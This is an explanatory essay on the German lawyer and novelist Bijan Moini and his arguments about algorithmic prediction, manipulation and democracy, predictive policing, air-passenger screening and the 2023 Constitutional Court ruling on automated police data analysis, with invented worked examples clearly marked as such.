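# Bijan Moini on freedom and democracy under algorithmic prediction and decision-making

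## Who Bijan Moini is and what kind of systems he writes about

Bijan Moini (born 1984) is a German lawyer, novelist and essayist. He writes about what happens to freedom and democracy when companies and public authorities use software to predict what people will do and then act on the predictions. He spent most of the past decade at the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (Society for Civil Rights, GFF), a Berlin organisation that brings test cases to defend fundamental rights. The systems he writes about range from police software to the recommendation feeds of social networks. He does not want to abolish them. "I am no enemy of technology", he told a local newspaper reporter in *Wir brauchen neue Grundrechte* (Jährig, 2022), adding that he wants a healthy balance between using technology and protecting data.

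### Career

Moini comes from near Karlsruhe and has German-Iranian roots, according to German Stories' short biography *Bijan Moini*. He studied law and political science in Munich and Paris. Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Federal Constitutional Court, supervised his doctoral thesis. According to GFF's staff profile *Bijan Moini*, the thesis dealt with whether the law permits an internet pillory for sex offenders, a public website that names those convicted. Supporters usually defend such registers as a warning about what those people may do next. So before he wrote about software, Moini had already worked on how far a state may act on a forecast about a person.

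After his legal clerkship in Berlin and Hong Kong, he spent three years at a commercial law firm in Berlin, where he also helped set up a pro bono asylum practice. The firm tested software that could find and rate particular contract clauses, work that clients normally pay lawyers a lot to do. Moini told Jährig that this made him wonder what happens in a world where artificial intelligence replaces human action. That gave him the idea for a novel, and he quit to write it.

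He began volunteering for the GFF in May 2017, joined its staff in March 2018 and began leading its legal team in autumn 2021. He became Legal Director later, since Ulf Buermeyer's *CV* lists Buermeyer in that post until May 2023. Moini's last large project there, which had little to do with algorithms, was heading the team behind a report of about 1,500 pages on the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). The report concludes that an application to ban the party would very probably succeed, according to GFF's *Nach einem Jahr Prüfung ist unser Gutachten fertig*. On 1 October 2026 he became a partner at the law firm Quadflieg Moini, according to Alexander Wallasch's *Bijan Moini* (2026), a hostile guest article by the lawyer Dirk Schmitz on Wallasch's opinion site.

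Since 2015, the GFF has pursued what it calls strategic litigation. It looks for cases whose outcome could change the law for many people, finds suitable claimants and supports them through the courts, sometimes for years. The GFF reports more than 5,000 supporting members in *Jobs* and says in *Unterstützen* that it is funded by donations and takes no state funding. Moini worked on one of its successes, a constitutional case decided in 2020 against the foreign intelligence service's surveillance of journalists abroad. In its pleadings, the GFF argues one side of a case, so Moini may not personally agree with every point, and judges often accept only some of them.

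Moini has also campaigned outside the courts for changes to the law. He became president of the foundation Jeder Mensch ("Every Person") in 2020, according to SILBERSALZ's *Dr. Bijan Moini* (2022). The foundation promotes six additions to the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The writer Ferdinand von Schirach set out these additions in a short book, and Moini helped to word two of them. One of the six proposed articles would give everyone the right to have any algorithm that burdens them be transparent, open to checking and fair. By May 2022, more than 250,000 people had signed up in support.

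### Books, essays and talks

Four books carry most of what he has to say to a general public:

- Moini's *Der Würfel* (2019), a novel about a Germany run by a perfect algorithm, won the 2020 German Science Fiction Prize for the best novel in German. Its publisher, Atrium, offers the foreign rights as *The Cube*.
- *Rettet die Freiheit!* (January 2020) is a short polemical essay. Its central thought, in a passage that the book podcast Deutsch Pipapo's *拯救我們的自由* reproduces alongside a Chinese translation, is that freedom in the digital age includes being able to form a will of one's own. The English edition is Moini's *Save Our Freedom* (2021), at 80 pages.
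- *Unser gutes Recht* (September 2021) explains the German legal system and the reasons behind its laws.
- *2033* (2025) is his second novel.

The essay states the argument most directly. Most criticism of prediction software concerns error and bias, but the algorithm in the novel *Der Würfel* makes no mistakes, so readers have to ask what, if anything, would still be wrong without error and bias. The novel is a thought experiment and does not provide evidence about existing software.

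The GFF offered Moini to journalists as a speaker on freedom and security, data protection, law and algorithms, and artificial intelligence. At the 2019 Chaos Communication Congress, a large annual gathering of hackers and digital rights activists, he gave a talk against storing air passengers' booking data, listed in CCC's *Bijan Moini*. He makes two podcasts, *Dein Gutes Recht* and *Schmetterlingseffekt*. In 2025 he wrote on the social network Bluesky that the tragedy of information technology is that a few well-meaning pioneers start something they believe will benefit society, and then the original idea gets poisoned, distorted or turned into its opposite. This view is fairly typical of Moini, who tends to blame the uses and incentives much more than the invention.

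### How a prediction-based system works

A prediction-based system is software that uses past data to estimate what a person will do or what will happen in a place. An online shop that lets customers pay by invoice after delivery, as many German shops do, could use one. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. The shop keeps records of past orders: the time, the value of the basket, the postcode, whether the customer was new, and whether the customer paid.
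2. Software searches the records for a pattern. Of 1,000 new customers who ordered goods worth more than €300 late at night, 80 never paid.
3. A new customer, Lena, places an order of just this kind. The software gives her a risk of non-payment of 80/1,000, or 8%.
4. The shop has set its limit at 5%, so the option to pay by invoice disappears from Lena's screen.

Commercial systems combine many more features in a statistical model instead of counting one group, but the order of the steps is the same.

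Two things about the example matter for everything Moini argues. First, the 8% describes 1,000 past customers who resemble Lena in a few respects, and 920 of them paid. If the shop refuses invoices to everyone like her, it turns away between eleven and twelve reliable customers for each one who would have defaulted. Lena can therefore have good reason to feel wrongly treated even if the estimate is accurate. Second, somebody at the shop chose the 5% limit; it did not come from the data. With a limit of 10%, Lena would have received her invoice on the same records and the same estimate.

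Police forecasting follows the same four steps, with burglary reports as the records and a patrol as the action. *Algorithmic Policing*, an explainer by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that studies automated systems, objects that the term "predictive policing" suggests the technology can really predict crimes. Böttcher (2020), in *Predictive Policing*, makes a similar point about German usage and prefers "prediction-based" to "predictive", since the software only calculates probabilities. Egbert, Esposito and Heimstädt (2021) address the step from forecast to patrol in *Vorhersagen und Entscheiden* ("Predicting and Deciding"), which examines how forecasting software affects police organisations' decisions.

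In the interview with Jährig, Moini says that the more data people give away about their lives, the better an AI can predict their behaviour. He concedes that no AI can yet predict exactly what he will do in five years, but he says fragments of that ability exist on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, where software can predict very well what he will click on next. His general rule is plausible for clicks, because a platform records enormous numbers of them and can check within seconds whether each prediction was right. The rule is much less reliable for rare events such as serious violence, because past cases are few, the outcome may take years to appear, and more data about everyone's daily life may not contain the information needed to predict them.

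### Prediction, decision and influence

Lena's shop also illustrates three activities that public debate often confuses. The 8% is a prediction, and as long as nobody acts on it, nothing changes for her. Removing the invoice option is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person made by software, or by a human who largely follows its output. The shop might also know from her earlier visits that she buys on impulse after eleven at night, and at that hour show her a countdown and a notice that only two pairs are left. It would then be trying to change what she wants, or at least how long she thinks about it, without refusing her anything.

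Any of these can occur without the others. A shop could refuse to let any new customer pay by invoice without predicting anything, and an ordinary window display influences passers-by without data about any of them. Prediction allows influence to be aimed at particular people. The legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the word "hypernudge" for this. A nudge is a way of arranging choices that steers people without forbidding them anything, and a hypernudge is one that software keeps adjusting to the individual as new data come in. Mein (2025), who directs an institute of digital ethics at the University of Luxembourg, adopts Yeung's claim that such feedback loops help shape people's basic intentions, and so their identity, as well as their immediate behaviour.

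That is a much stronger claim than that software can guess the next click, and evidence for the weaker claim does not establish it. Moini's claim about social networks is somewhere between the two in strength. He says that the better the algorithm is, the longer he stays on the platform and the more targeted advertising the company can show him. This is surely right about the business model. But a feed that keeps a person on the platform for an extra hour may have changed her wishes or may only have served them better, and we can't tell which from the extra hour alone.

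The remedies also differ. A right to have a human review the decision might get Lena her invoice, but it would do nothing about the countdown.

### The constitutional complaint and informational self-determination

When the German state runs or permits such a system, the dispute often ends at the Federal Constitutional Court in Karlsruhe, usually through a constitutional complaint (*Verfassungsbeschwerde*). Anyone may file one, free of charge, by arguing that a public authority, whether an agency, a court or parliament, has violated their own fundamental rights. Complainants must normally go through the other courts first. They can challenge a statute directly only within a year of its entry into force, and only if it affects them personally, at present and without any further official act. Secret surveillance makes that last condition hard to meet because the people under surveillance do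 not find out, so the Court accepts complainants who can show that the measure is reasonably likely to affect them. If they win, the Court can void the statute or leave it in force for a limited time under conditions. The GFF cannot ordinarily complain on behalf of the public, so it looks for individuals whom a law affects. It obtained the Court's 2023 judgment on automated data analysis by the police this way.

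GFF is preparing a new complaint of this kind. Its appeal for donations, *Beide Klagen 2027 ermöglichen!* (2026), describes a federal plan to let software compare the faces of suspects, witnesses and even victims of crime with photographs from the internet, and to link police databases. GFF budgets €50,000 for the case. Lena could not bring such a complaint against her shop before the Federal Constitutional Court, because fundamental rights bind the state directly and private companies only indirectly. She would have to rely on data protection or consumer law in the ordinary courts.

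Most of these cases centre on informational self-determination, the right to decide on the disclosure and use of one's personal data. This right does not appear in the text of the constitution. The Court derived it from the general right of personality and the guarantee of human dignity in a 1983 judgment on a planned national census. The state may restrict it only by a statute that makes its purpose clear and is proportionate to that purpose. The Court also held that no data is trivial under automated processing, because a detail that is harmless by itself can become revealing when combined with others. A postcode and the time of an order are such details.

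The right still fits prediction imperfectly. It gives Lena a say over her own records, but the pattern used to deny her the invoice came from 1,000 other customers, and she can't control what they disclose. If most people hand over their data, a person who shares almost nothing can still get a score, perhaps a bad one, because sharing little may itself correlate with non-payment in the records.

Moini makes three main objections to prediction-based systems. First, he argues that software which predicts and steers behaviour can take away people's ability to form a will of their own, and that democracy depends on this ability. Second, he argues that authorities treat innocent people as suspects when they search everyone's data for likely offenders. Third, he argues that scores and automated decisions can disadvantage people because of features such as their origin, even if nobody intended it.

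## Freedom to form one's own will, and why democracy depends on it

Moini's argument about the will starts from a definition of freedom in *Rettet die Freiheit!* (p. 16, in a passage reproduced by Deutsch Pipapo). He writes that respect for civil liberties is necessary for true freedom but not sufficient. People must also have the freedom to be free, which he says, following the philosopher Hannah Arendt, requires freedom from want. For the digital age he adds the ability to form a will of one's own, which he equates with being free from manipulation.

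The wording echoes the title of Arendt's posthumously published essay *The Freedom to Be Free*, where she argued that people have to escape fear and poverty before they can take part in politics. Moini adds a similar requirement, arguing that a citizen can have every constitutional right and enough to eat and still be unfree if somebody else has arranged what she wants.

The American philosophers Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) hold a similar view. In *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology*, they imagine three people whom nobody is actively stopping from doing anything. One woman may vote only with her husband's permission, which he gives. A wheelchair user has the right to vote, but the polling station has stairs and no ramp. Another woman grew up in a closed religious community and absorbed its ideas so thoroughly that she wants nothing it forbids. In their view all three lack freedom,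 because freedom requires both the absence of domination (power that others could use against a person as they please) and a decent "quality of agency", which includes having acquired one's wishes in an acceptable way. Moini's definition fits the woman from the religious community well, but it doesn't cover the husband's power over his wife, a kind of power that matters a lot for *Der Würfel*.

According to *Save Freedom!*, German Stories' announcement of a 2024 book presentation in Taipei, Moini sees freedom in danger from surveillance capitalism, right-wing populism and a security-focused state. Surveillance capitalism is the business of recording what people do to predict and influence it for profit. Right-wing populists in government can weaken courts and minority rights, and a security-focused state collects ever more data about everyone to prevent crime. Only surveillance capitalism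 mainly affects how people form their will, while the other two threaten civil liberties through the familiar means of laws and police.

Moini writes that the attacks on the will go largely unnoticed, and that civil liberties crumble in the process. He does not explain the connection in that passage, but it may be that people who no longer miss their freedom stop defending it. His English-language publisher similarly presents the book as a warning about freedoms that people give up voluntarily.

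### The contented citizens of *Der Würfel*

Moini's first novel is a good test of the definition because it rules out poverty and crime, as well as error and bias, as explanations for anything still wrong with its Germany. Its algorithm, the Cube, pays everyone a basic income, so nobody is in want, and stops crimes before they happen, so few people have reason to be afraid. In return it collects even the most intimate data. Jährig sums up the social contract as data for provision, with people earning more the more they reveal.

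One answer is that the contented citizens are like the wife whose husband lets her vote. An autonomous algorithm that knows everyone's secrets and pays everyone's income could make life very hard for any of them, even if it treats them well today. On Rubel and colleagues' account, that possibility already makes the citizens less free. Rubel and colleagues also imagine an addict who can always afford his addiction. He is never frustrated, but he still lacks freedom in the fullest sense. So the citizens' contentment doesn't show whether anything is missing.

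Moini complicates his own side's case with Dalia, a young woman who has run away from a sect that rejects progress and who wants nothing more than to live under the Cube. She resembles the person from the closed religious community, except that she got out. This wish may well be the most independent decision she has ever made. If so, a person can freely choose a life in which software predicts her, and a critic who tells Dalia that she doesn't really want that life is treating her somewhat as the sect did.

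Taso, the 28-year-old hero, instead makes all his decisions by throwing dice or tossing a coin, to deceive the Cube about his preferences. Is he freer than his neighbours? Suppose he has six ways to spend an evening and lets a fair die choose. The Cube can guess the result only one time in six, but Taso gets the evening he would have liked best no more often than that. If he assigned four faces of the die to his favourite, he would get it two times in three, but a Cube that knew his taste would guess right just as often. To be less predictable, he has to accept more evenings he didn't want.

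Throwing dice protects Taso from being steered, because the Cube can't learn what tempts him from choices that have nothing to do with his tastes. Similarly, a goalkeeper can't exploit a penalty taker who picks his side at random. Throwing the dice is also Taso's own decision, though a completely predictable one. The publisher describes him as "lonely but not unhappy", which seems about right. But he governs himself very little when he lets dice choose for him, so freedom can't consist in being unpredictable.

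Moini does not recommend Taso's life. He told Jährig that he believes technology makes people happy because it gives them more time for things they enjoy. He complains that the real world offers a worse bargain than the novel does, because social networks also take people's data but without providing for anyone.

### From predicting people to steering them

Moini does not set out his case in numbered steps, but it needs something like these four premises:

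1. Given enough data, software can predict what people will do.
2. Whoever can predict people's behaviour can steer it.
3. A choice that somebody else has steered is not a person's own.
4. Democracy depends on citizens making their own choices.

If all four are true, predicting people on a large scale undermines democracy. Each of them needs some repair.

The first claim, that people's behavior can be predicted, holds better for clicks than for rare events, and even where it is true, predictability is harmless by itself. Lena's friends can predict that she will order the same pizza as last time and return a wallet she finds in the street. Nobody thinks she is less free for it. She returns wallets because she has a firm will, so predictability can even be a sign of one. A platform differs from her friends in what it can do with its predictions, and in how little she can predict about it.

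Daniel Solove, an American law professor, thinks that prediction restricts people even if nobody steers them. He summarises *The Prediction Society* (2025), an article he wrote with Yuki Matsumi, on the blog of his company TeachPrivacy. They argue that predictive algorithms assume past patterns will continue, and that institutions help make this true by acting on it. If a bank refuses someone a loan because similar applicants failed to repay, he cannot show that he would have repaid. People sometimes change course unexpectedly, but the software treats these "swerves" as noise. Arendt made a related point decades earlier in *On Violence*, where she wrote that forecasts describe what will probably happen if people do not act and nothing unexpected occurs.

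This worry differs from Moini's because the refused applicant still wants what he wanted before, but has lost an opportunity. Solove cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that accurate prediction of people's social behaviour is not a solvable technical problem. If they are right, nobody will ever build the Cube, and there is less reason to fear that software will steer people through their whole lives, but more reason to fear that institutions will treat people unfairly on the basis of bad forecasts. A critic can't easily raise both objections against the same system, since Moini's requires the predictions to be good and the objection about unfair treatment is strongest when they are poor.

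The step from prediction to steering is the weakest of the four. An astronomer can predict an eclipse and do nothing about it. Suppose Lena's shop knows that 55 out of 100 late-night visitors like her will buy. This forecast could be perfect, and the shop would still have no idea whether a countdown on the screen makes any difference. To find out, it has to show the countdown to a random half of the visitors and compare. If 60 in 100 buy with the countdown and 55 without, the countdown has changed the outcome for about five people in 100. The other 55 would have bought anyway. (The numbers are again invented.)

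So steering people requires control over what they see and the ability to test how they react, and large platforms have both. With these requirements added, the premise is reasonable, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that platforms can shift the behaviour of some people some of the time. Researchers can find out how many only by running an experiment.

The claim that steered choices are not one's own is too broad, because parents, teachers and campaign speakers steer people constantly, and no actual person has a will that nobody has influenced. Moini's own word, manipulation, is narrower. Rubel and colleagues offer some help in separating it from ordinary influence. They describe platforms that build habits in their users the way casinos do, systems that exploit the limits of human attention and reasoning, and online environments so toxic that people can't think well in them.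 Their extreme example is people who played a game in an internet café for some fifty hours until they died of exhaustion. It's hard to believe that anybody authentically wanted that. Most screen time is nothing like it. If a shop tells Lena that only two pairs of shoes are left, and this is true, she has a reason to hurry. If the shop has made the number up, or saves the notice for the hour when she resists least, it is exploiting a weakness of hers.

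A common reply is that people know all this and join in anyway because they like the service. The interviewee in Geyer's *Echt jetzt?* answers that the benefits are obvious, while people lack the imagination for the possible harms. Companies can infer even religious beliefs and sexual preferences from data that seem banal to users, which is a good reason to doubt that users who click "accept" have consented to everything that follows. But some users, like Dalia, fully understand the exchange and would agree to it again, so this is not a reason to doubt everyone's consent.

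Rubel and colleagues say explicitly that their example of the closed community does not justify calling any real person's wishes inauthentic. Moini would do well to follow the same rule. He can criticise a technique as manipulative, which is also the approach of the *Jeder Mensch* article on digital self-determination, without telling its users what they truly want.

### Steered voters

Democracy depends on citizens being able to judge a government and remove it. They don't have to be free of all influence, since voters have always listened to priests, newspapers and their families, and elections have worked tolerably well. Two kinds of steering threaten this ability in particular. If a campaign sends a message only to the people most likely to believe it, opponents don't see it and can't answer it as they could answer a speech. And if a government can shape what voters want, elections no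 longer check its power, because it has influenced how voters judge it.

In *Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur*, Helbing, Frey and seven other experts express a similar fear, warning that big data combined with nudging could become a powerful tool for controlling citizens remotely. Their text is an appeal, however, and whether targeted messages change political views has to be tested by experiment.

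Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts ran an experiment in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models* (2024). OpenAI's model GPT-4 wrote short messages on four political issues. The researchers randomly assigned 8,587 people to read a message tailored to their age, politics and other traits, an untailored message, or no message. The untailored messages raised support for the position in question by 6.2 percentage points and the tailored ones by 4.8. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not detect any benefit from using personal data.

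Other results are more favourable to targeting. Ben Tappin and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), tested advertisements in advance and then showed each person the one that should work best on people like them. In one of their two studies, this beat other strategies by 70% or more on average. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of two policy issues, and targeting by more than one personal trait brought no further gain. Both teams used surveys to measure opinions about policies. Votes are harder to change because voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side and often decided years ago which party they prefer.

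This evidence does not strongly support the idea that an algorithm can find each voter's weak spot and change her vote, though it would be rash to call the idea refuted. GPT-4 is several generations old, a single short message is little exposure compared with months of a personalised feed, and a shift of one point can decide a close election. The result should still affect which remedies look promising. Since October 2025, European Union rules have forbidden online political advertisers to profile people by sensitive data such as their political opinions. This usefully makes it harder to send hidden messages to selected groups. But if untailored messages written by a language model persuade just as well, data protection will not stop these models from persuading voters.

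### Chilling effects

Surveillance can also weaken democracy without accurate prediction, through a chilling effect, in which people refrain from something lawful because somebody may be watching or assessing them. In its 1983 census judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court reasoned that people who expect the authorities to record their attendance at a meeting may stay away. The Court saw this as a loss for the common good as well as for those people, because a free democracy relies on citizens who act and take part.

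This chilling effect could be one way in which civil liberties "crumble", to use Moini's word, since a right to demonstrate is worth little if people are afraid to use it. But it doesn't fit neatly with his definition of freedom. A woman who stays at home because she fears a camera at the demonstration has still formed her own will, which is to go. Because manipulation changes what people want and a chilling effect stops them from acting on it, evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

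Researchers have found growing signs that the state's powers to collect data have a chilling effect, but they still dispute whether it exists and need more studies. The effect is hard to measure because someone who stays away from a meeting leaves no record of having wanted to attend. Surveys can ask people what they would do under surveillance, but their answers may not match their conduct. If believing they are under surveillance is enough to deter people, then civil rights campaigners who exaggerate the surveillance can deter them too.

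### When another government inherits the data

Two of the dangers on Moini's list, the security-focused state and right-wing populism, are worse in combination. A moderate government may give the police new powers and use them with restraint, but the next government can then use them without restraint. *2033*, the novel Moini published while he was still working for the GFF, may contain this argument. In it, a far-right party called AUFSTAND ("uprising") holds the chancellorship. Prosecutors accuse the secretary general of the only opposition party of being behind a bomb attack on AUFSTAND's headquarters. If the court convicts her, her party could face a ban, and AUFSTAND would be free to abolish the constitution.

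The plot therefore centres on a criminal trial and a party ban. Surveillance does not appear in the novel's synopsis, so *2033* is not good evidence that Moini makes the argument about surveillance powers. The plot does have a similar structure to that argument, because Germany's constitution allows party bans to protect democracy, and in the novel the wrong government is about to use one to destroy it.

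This similarity is a problem for anyone who argues against surveillance only because it could be misused. Moini himself led the work on a report that supports banning the AfD. If the chance of misuse were enough to rule out a power, it would also rule out party bans and most of criminal law. The argument has to compare powers by how much they help now, how much damage a hostile government could do with them, and who could stop that government. Party bans have a strong safeguard because only the Federal Constitutional Court can impose them, while police can usually search a database without a court's approval.

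Friedl and Rolfes (2024) examine this weakness in *Datenschutz gegen digitalen Autoritarismus*. They warn that authoritarian parties in a state government could try to neutralise the independent data protection authorities that are supposed to prevent the state from misusing its data. The safeguard would then fail when people need it. This matters in Germany because the states run most of the police. The AfD could soon govern Saxony-Anhalt, according to *Gegen die Machtpläne der AfD* (2026), a November commentary from Deutschlandfunk Kultur.

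Existing records make it faster and cheaper for an authoritarian government to build its own systems, though defenders of police databases can reply that it would build them anyway. A determined government can indeed order new software. In the United States, the software company Palantir has been developing a platform called ImmigrationOS for Donald Trump's government for $30 million, according to Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik (2025). It is meant to combine data on migrants, track their location almost in real time and speed up arrests and deportations. But the price is very low for a state, partly because the software can draw on records that already exist. A government that first had to collect the data would need far more time, and its opponents would have more time to go to court.

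The company that supplies the software can gain power as well. In *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, Kelber (2026) argues that police systems such as Palantir's shift power twice, from citizens to the state and from the democratically controlled state to private firms. He wants the police to have modern technology, but with clear red lines and in open systems that outsiders can inspect and that are subject only to European law. Open systems would make the state less dependent on a supplier, but they would work just as well for an authoritarian government. Only limits on what data the state collects and how long it keeps them would help against that danger, because a later government cannot search data that its predecessors never stored.

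## Suspicion without cause: predictive policing and the presumption of innocence

The Cube can prevent crimes only by watching people who have not committed any. Moini objects that real authorities also treat innocent people as suspects when they search everyone's data.

A lawyer may take the objection to mean that predictive policing breaches the presumption of innocence, the right of anyone charged with a crime to be treated as innocent until proven guilty. Most people probably take it to mean that the state should leave them alone unless they have given it a reason not to. This looser claim is easier to defend, and German constitutional law protects much of it under another name.

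In predictive policing, police use data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. A forecast that a particular man will commit a robbery is much closer to an accusation than a forecast that burglars will return to a certain street, which implicates nobody, although residents may meet more patrols. Most of the German litigation concerns automated data analysis, in which software joins and searches separate police databases, with or without making a forecast. Experts disagreed about whether the system in the state of Hesse was predictive policing, according to DW's *Germany* (2022), and the Hessian police said it only collated data they already had.

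### What the legal right covers

The European Convention on Human Rights grants the presumption of innocence to everyone "charged with a criminal offence". Suppose software ranks a man as a likely burglar and the police send a car past his house every night. No burglary has happened and nobody has charged him, so on the ordinary reading the right does not apply. German law also separates preventing crime from prosecuting it, and lets officers act against a danger before anyone has proved anything. If they had to presume a man harmless until he was convicted, they could not stop him from walking into a school with a gun.

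In *Applying the Presumption of Innocence to Policing with AI*, the legal scholar Kelly Blount argues for extending the presumption of innocence to predictive policing, which she considers comparable to a traditional criminal investigation in substance and scope. Predictive policing relies on old arrest records, which generally do not show whether a case ended in conviction, dismissal or acquittal. The police may therefore act on an arrest even though a court later cleared the person. If they do, the presumption gives that person little protection after the trial.

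The European Court of Human Rights came close to this idea in 2008, in *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*. British police had kept the fingerprints and DNA of an acquitted boy and of a man whose case prosecutors had dropped. The judges worried that this treated unconvicted people like convicts and mentioned the presumption of innocence, but the violation they found was of the right to private life.

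Blount's argument is persuasive for people with an old arrest, and it suggests a simple remedy, which is to record how each case ended. It does not help people with no record whom software picks out because of their contacts or travel, and Moini's objection is mainly about them. So the claim that predictive policing breaches the legal presumption of innocence is mostly wrong as a description of current law.

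That leaves the expectation of being left alone. If a computer takes no more than a second to check a woman's data and finds nothing, perhaps she doesn't lose much, as long as the computer never makes mistakes.

### Why rare crimes produce false suspects

Suppose the police screen 1,000,000 people, of whom 100 are planning a serious crime. The software is 99% accurate in both directions: it flags 99% of the offenders and clears 99% of everyone else. (The numbers are invented, and the accuracy is generous.)

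1. Of the 100 offenders, it flags 99.
2. Of the 999,900 innocent people, it wrongly flags 1%, or 9,999.
3. The police now have 10,098 names, and fewer than one in a hundred belongs to an offender.

Such a large share of the flags are wrong mainly because the crime is rare. If 10,000 of the million were offenders, the same software would flag 9,900 of them and 9,900 innocent people, so half the names would be right. With only 100 offenders, it would have to clear 99.99% of innocent people for half the names to be right.

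The software in the example is somewhat useful, since being flagged raises a person's chance of being an offender from one in 10,000 to about one in 102. That may justify a brief look at a file, but it does not come close to justifying a search of somebody's home. An officer who hears only that the software is "99% accurate" may easily think such a search is justified.

### Air passengers

Since May 2018 airlines have had to send booking data to Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), which checks them against police search databases and can also compare them with patterns of suspicious travel. According to Externer Datenschutzbeauftragter Dresden, a data protection consultancy, the BKA stored and analysed the records of 145,821,880 passengers between August 2018 and April 2022, and about 61% of these records were collected and stored without cause. If the BKA had wrongly flagged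 1% of the passengers, it would have had nearly 1.5 million false suspects.

According to figures cited by the Court of Justice of the European Union, staff who reviewed automated matches across the EU in 2018 and 2019 had to reject at least five out of six. Even a confirmed match does not mean that the person was convicted. This error rate is high, but far lower than in the invented example, probably because much of the screening looks for people the police already want rather than guessing which unknown travellers are dangerous.

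In May 2019, the GFF announced lawsuits against the screening in the administrative court in Wiesbaden and several civil courts, according to Wahl (2019) in *Collection of PNR Data Under Judicial Scrutiny in Germany*. Moini argued against the scheme in his talk at that year's Chaos Communication Congress, but the court papers came from other lawyers. Geulen and Klinger (2019) represented the plaintiff Emilio De Capitani in *Complaint and Application for a Temporary Injunction*. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that the scheme was compatible with EU law and referred two cases to the EU court, one on flights leaving the EU and one on flights within it, according to Wahl (2020) in *German Court Asks CJEU about Compatibility of PNR Legislation*.

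The EU court gave its main ruling on 21 June 2022 in a Belgian case brought by the human rights group Ligue des droits humains. It upheld the EU directive behind the screening but interpreted it narrowly. States may screen passengers only to fight terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel. They may screen passengers on all flights within the EU only while they face a real terrorist threat, and they may not keep everyone's data for five years. A person must check each match before the authorities act on it.

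The ruling also excludes self-learning systems from this screening, because the directive requires the authorities to fix their search criteria in advance and such systems can change the criteria without human review. The judges added that if nobody can tell why a program produced a match, staff cannot review it properly and the passenger cannot effectively challenge it in court. The Bundestag's research service concluded that the BKA has to apply the German statute in line with the ruling.

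### The 2023 judgment on police data analysis

The leading German decision is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* of 16 February 2023, on the police laws of Hesse and Hamburg. Eleven people brought the complaints with the GFF's support. Moini represented one of the six complainants in the Hamburg case, which the GFF filed in November 2020 with a journalists' union and several other groups, according to GFF's *Trojans for the Office for the Protection of the Constitution*. One of the complainants was Britta Eder, a Hamburg criminal defence lawyer. Because of her work, software that maps connections between people would find many that lead to her.

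Hesse bought Palantir's Gotham software in 2017 and runs it as hessenDATA. The platform automatically draws on three police databases: law enforcement records, data that officers keep for future investigations, and the system they use to manage all their cases. It also uses telephone records and the contents of seized mobile phones, and officers can request further sources. The Hessian ministry told the Court that 2,099 people had access.

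Suppose Lena, the customer from the online shop, sees a car accident in Frankfurt and gives the police her name as a witness. Her name enters the case management system and, from there, the platform. The judges asked how the police could ensure that such entries had anything to do with preventing serious crime. The ministry's reply clearly shows what Moini objects to. It said that nobody in the data was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because anyone the police had documented was involved.

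The Court treated joining these data as a new intrusion, even though the police already held all of them lawfully. Its reasoning starts from purpose limitation, the principle that data may be used only for the purpose for which they were collected or for comparably weighty ones. Judges developed this principle when people did most of the linking by hand, which limited how much they could find out. The software is designed to remove that limit. It can reveal movements, relationships and habits that no single database contains, and create suspicions that nobody had before. The Court accepted this as a legitimate way to fight serious crime but required a separate justification for it.

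How strong the justification must be depends on the data and the methods that the law allows. Franziska Görlitz, a lawyer at the GFF, put the rule briefly in heise online's *Police data analysis*: the more invasive the technology, the higher the hurdles. The Court's scale looks roughly like this:

| What the law allows | What it must require |
|---|---|
| Broad data and open-ended methods, which can produce detailed profiles or rate how dangerous a person is | An identifiable danger to a particularly weighty interest, such as life, liberty or the security of the state |
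| Data and methods that the law itself clearly limits, so that the intrusion is less serious | Either an identifiable danger to an interest of considerable weight, or a particularly weighty interest with a lower threshold |
| Only what officers could also find by hand, if more slowly, or only forecasts about places | Respect for the original purposes of the data may be enough |

A danger can be identifiable before an attack is imminent, but specific facts must indicate what kind of incident may happen within a foreseeable time and who is likely to be involved. A tip that two known men are buying chemicals for a bomb would probably qualify, but a statistical finding that men with a certain travel history are more often violent would not.

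The Court was especially critical of searches that look for unusual patterns in everyone's data rather than starting from the facts of a case. Such searches produce the suspicion that should have justified them. A law that lets the police analyse data before there is any identifiable danger must expressly exclude self-learning systems.

Neither state's law contained meaningful limits. Hamburg had replaced the word "analysis" with "interpretation" to signal that its police would not use self-learning algorithms, but the judges found no significant difference between the two terms. The Court assessed all the intrusions that the laws allowed, even though the technology could not yet carry out all of them, and even if the authorities did not intend to use their powers in full. This approach also protects people against a later government that does intend to.

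The judges struck down only the power to analyse data as a precaution against future crimes. This power became void at once in Hamburg, where the police had never used it. Police in Hesse could keep using it until 30 September 2023 at the latest, but only if specific facts pointed to a particularly serious crime already committed and they expected similar crimes that would endanger lives or the state. They had to justify each analysis in writing and leave out data from wiretaps and undercover work. The judges left in place the power to analyse data to avert an existing danger, because the complainants had not shown in enough detail how it might violate their rights.

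The judgment rests on informational self-determination rather than the presumption of innocence. This suits Moini's purposes better because it protects everyone whose data the software processes, including a witness like Lena, who will never face charges. It is also weaker in one respect, since a legislature can satisfy it with a more careful statute and keep the software.

### The case for the software

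The police have serious arguments. The Hessian government told the Court that investigators of terrorism and organised crime face growing streams of data in many formats, and that a conventional search can't find the relevant items, especially under time pressure. When Hesse introduced its law, it pointed to the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU, a case in which authorities had not shared information properly. The detectives' union BDK read the judgment as confirming that the police may use such analysis against serious crime, and said forces across Germany urgently needed it. Supporters also credit the software with solving murders and preventing attacks.

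A prevented attack is a strong argument for having the software, but it gives little reason to reject the Court's limits. Police who know of a concrete plot can usually show an identifiable danger, and the judgment lets them use even very powerful analysis in that case. Hesse reported about 14,000 uses a year, of which 2,000 served to avert a danger and 12,000 were precautionary, so the dispute was mainly about the less urgent, precautionary uses. It is also hard to tell from a success story whether investigators would have found the same suspect without the platform.

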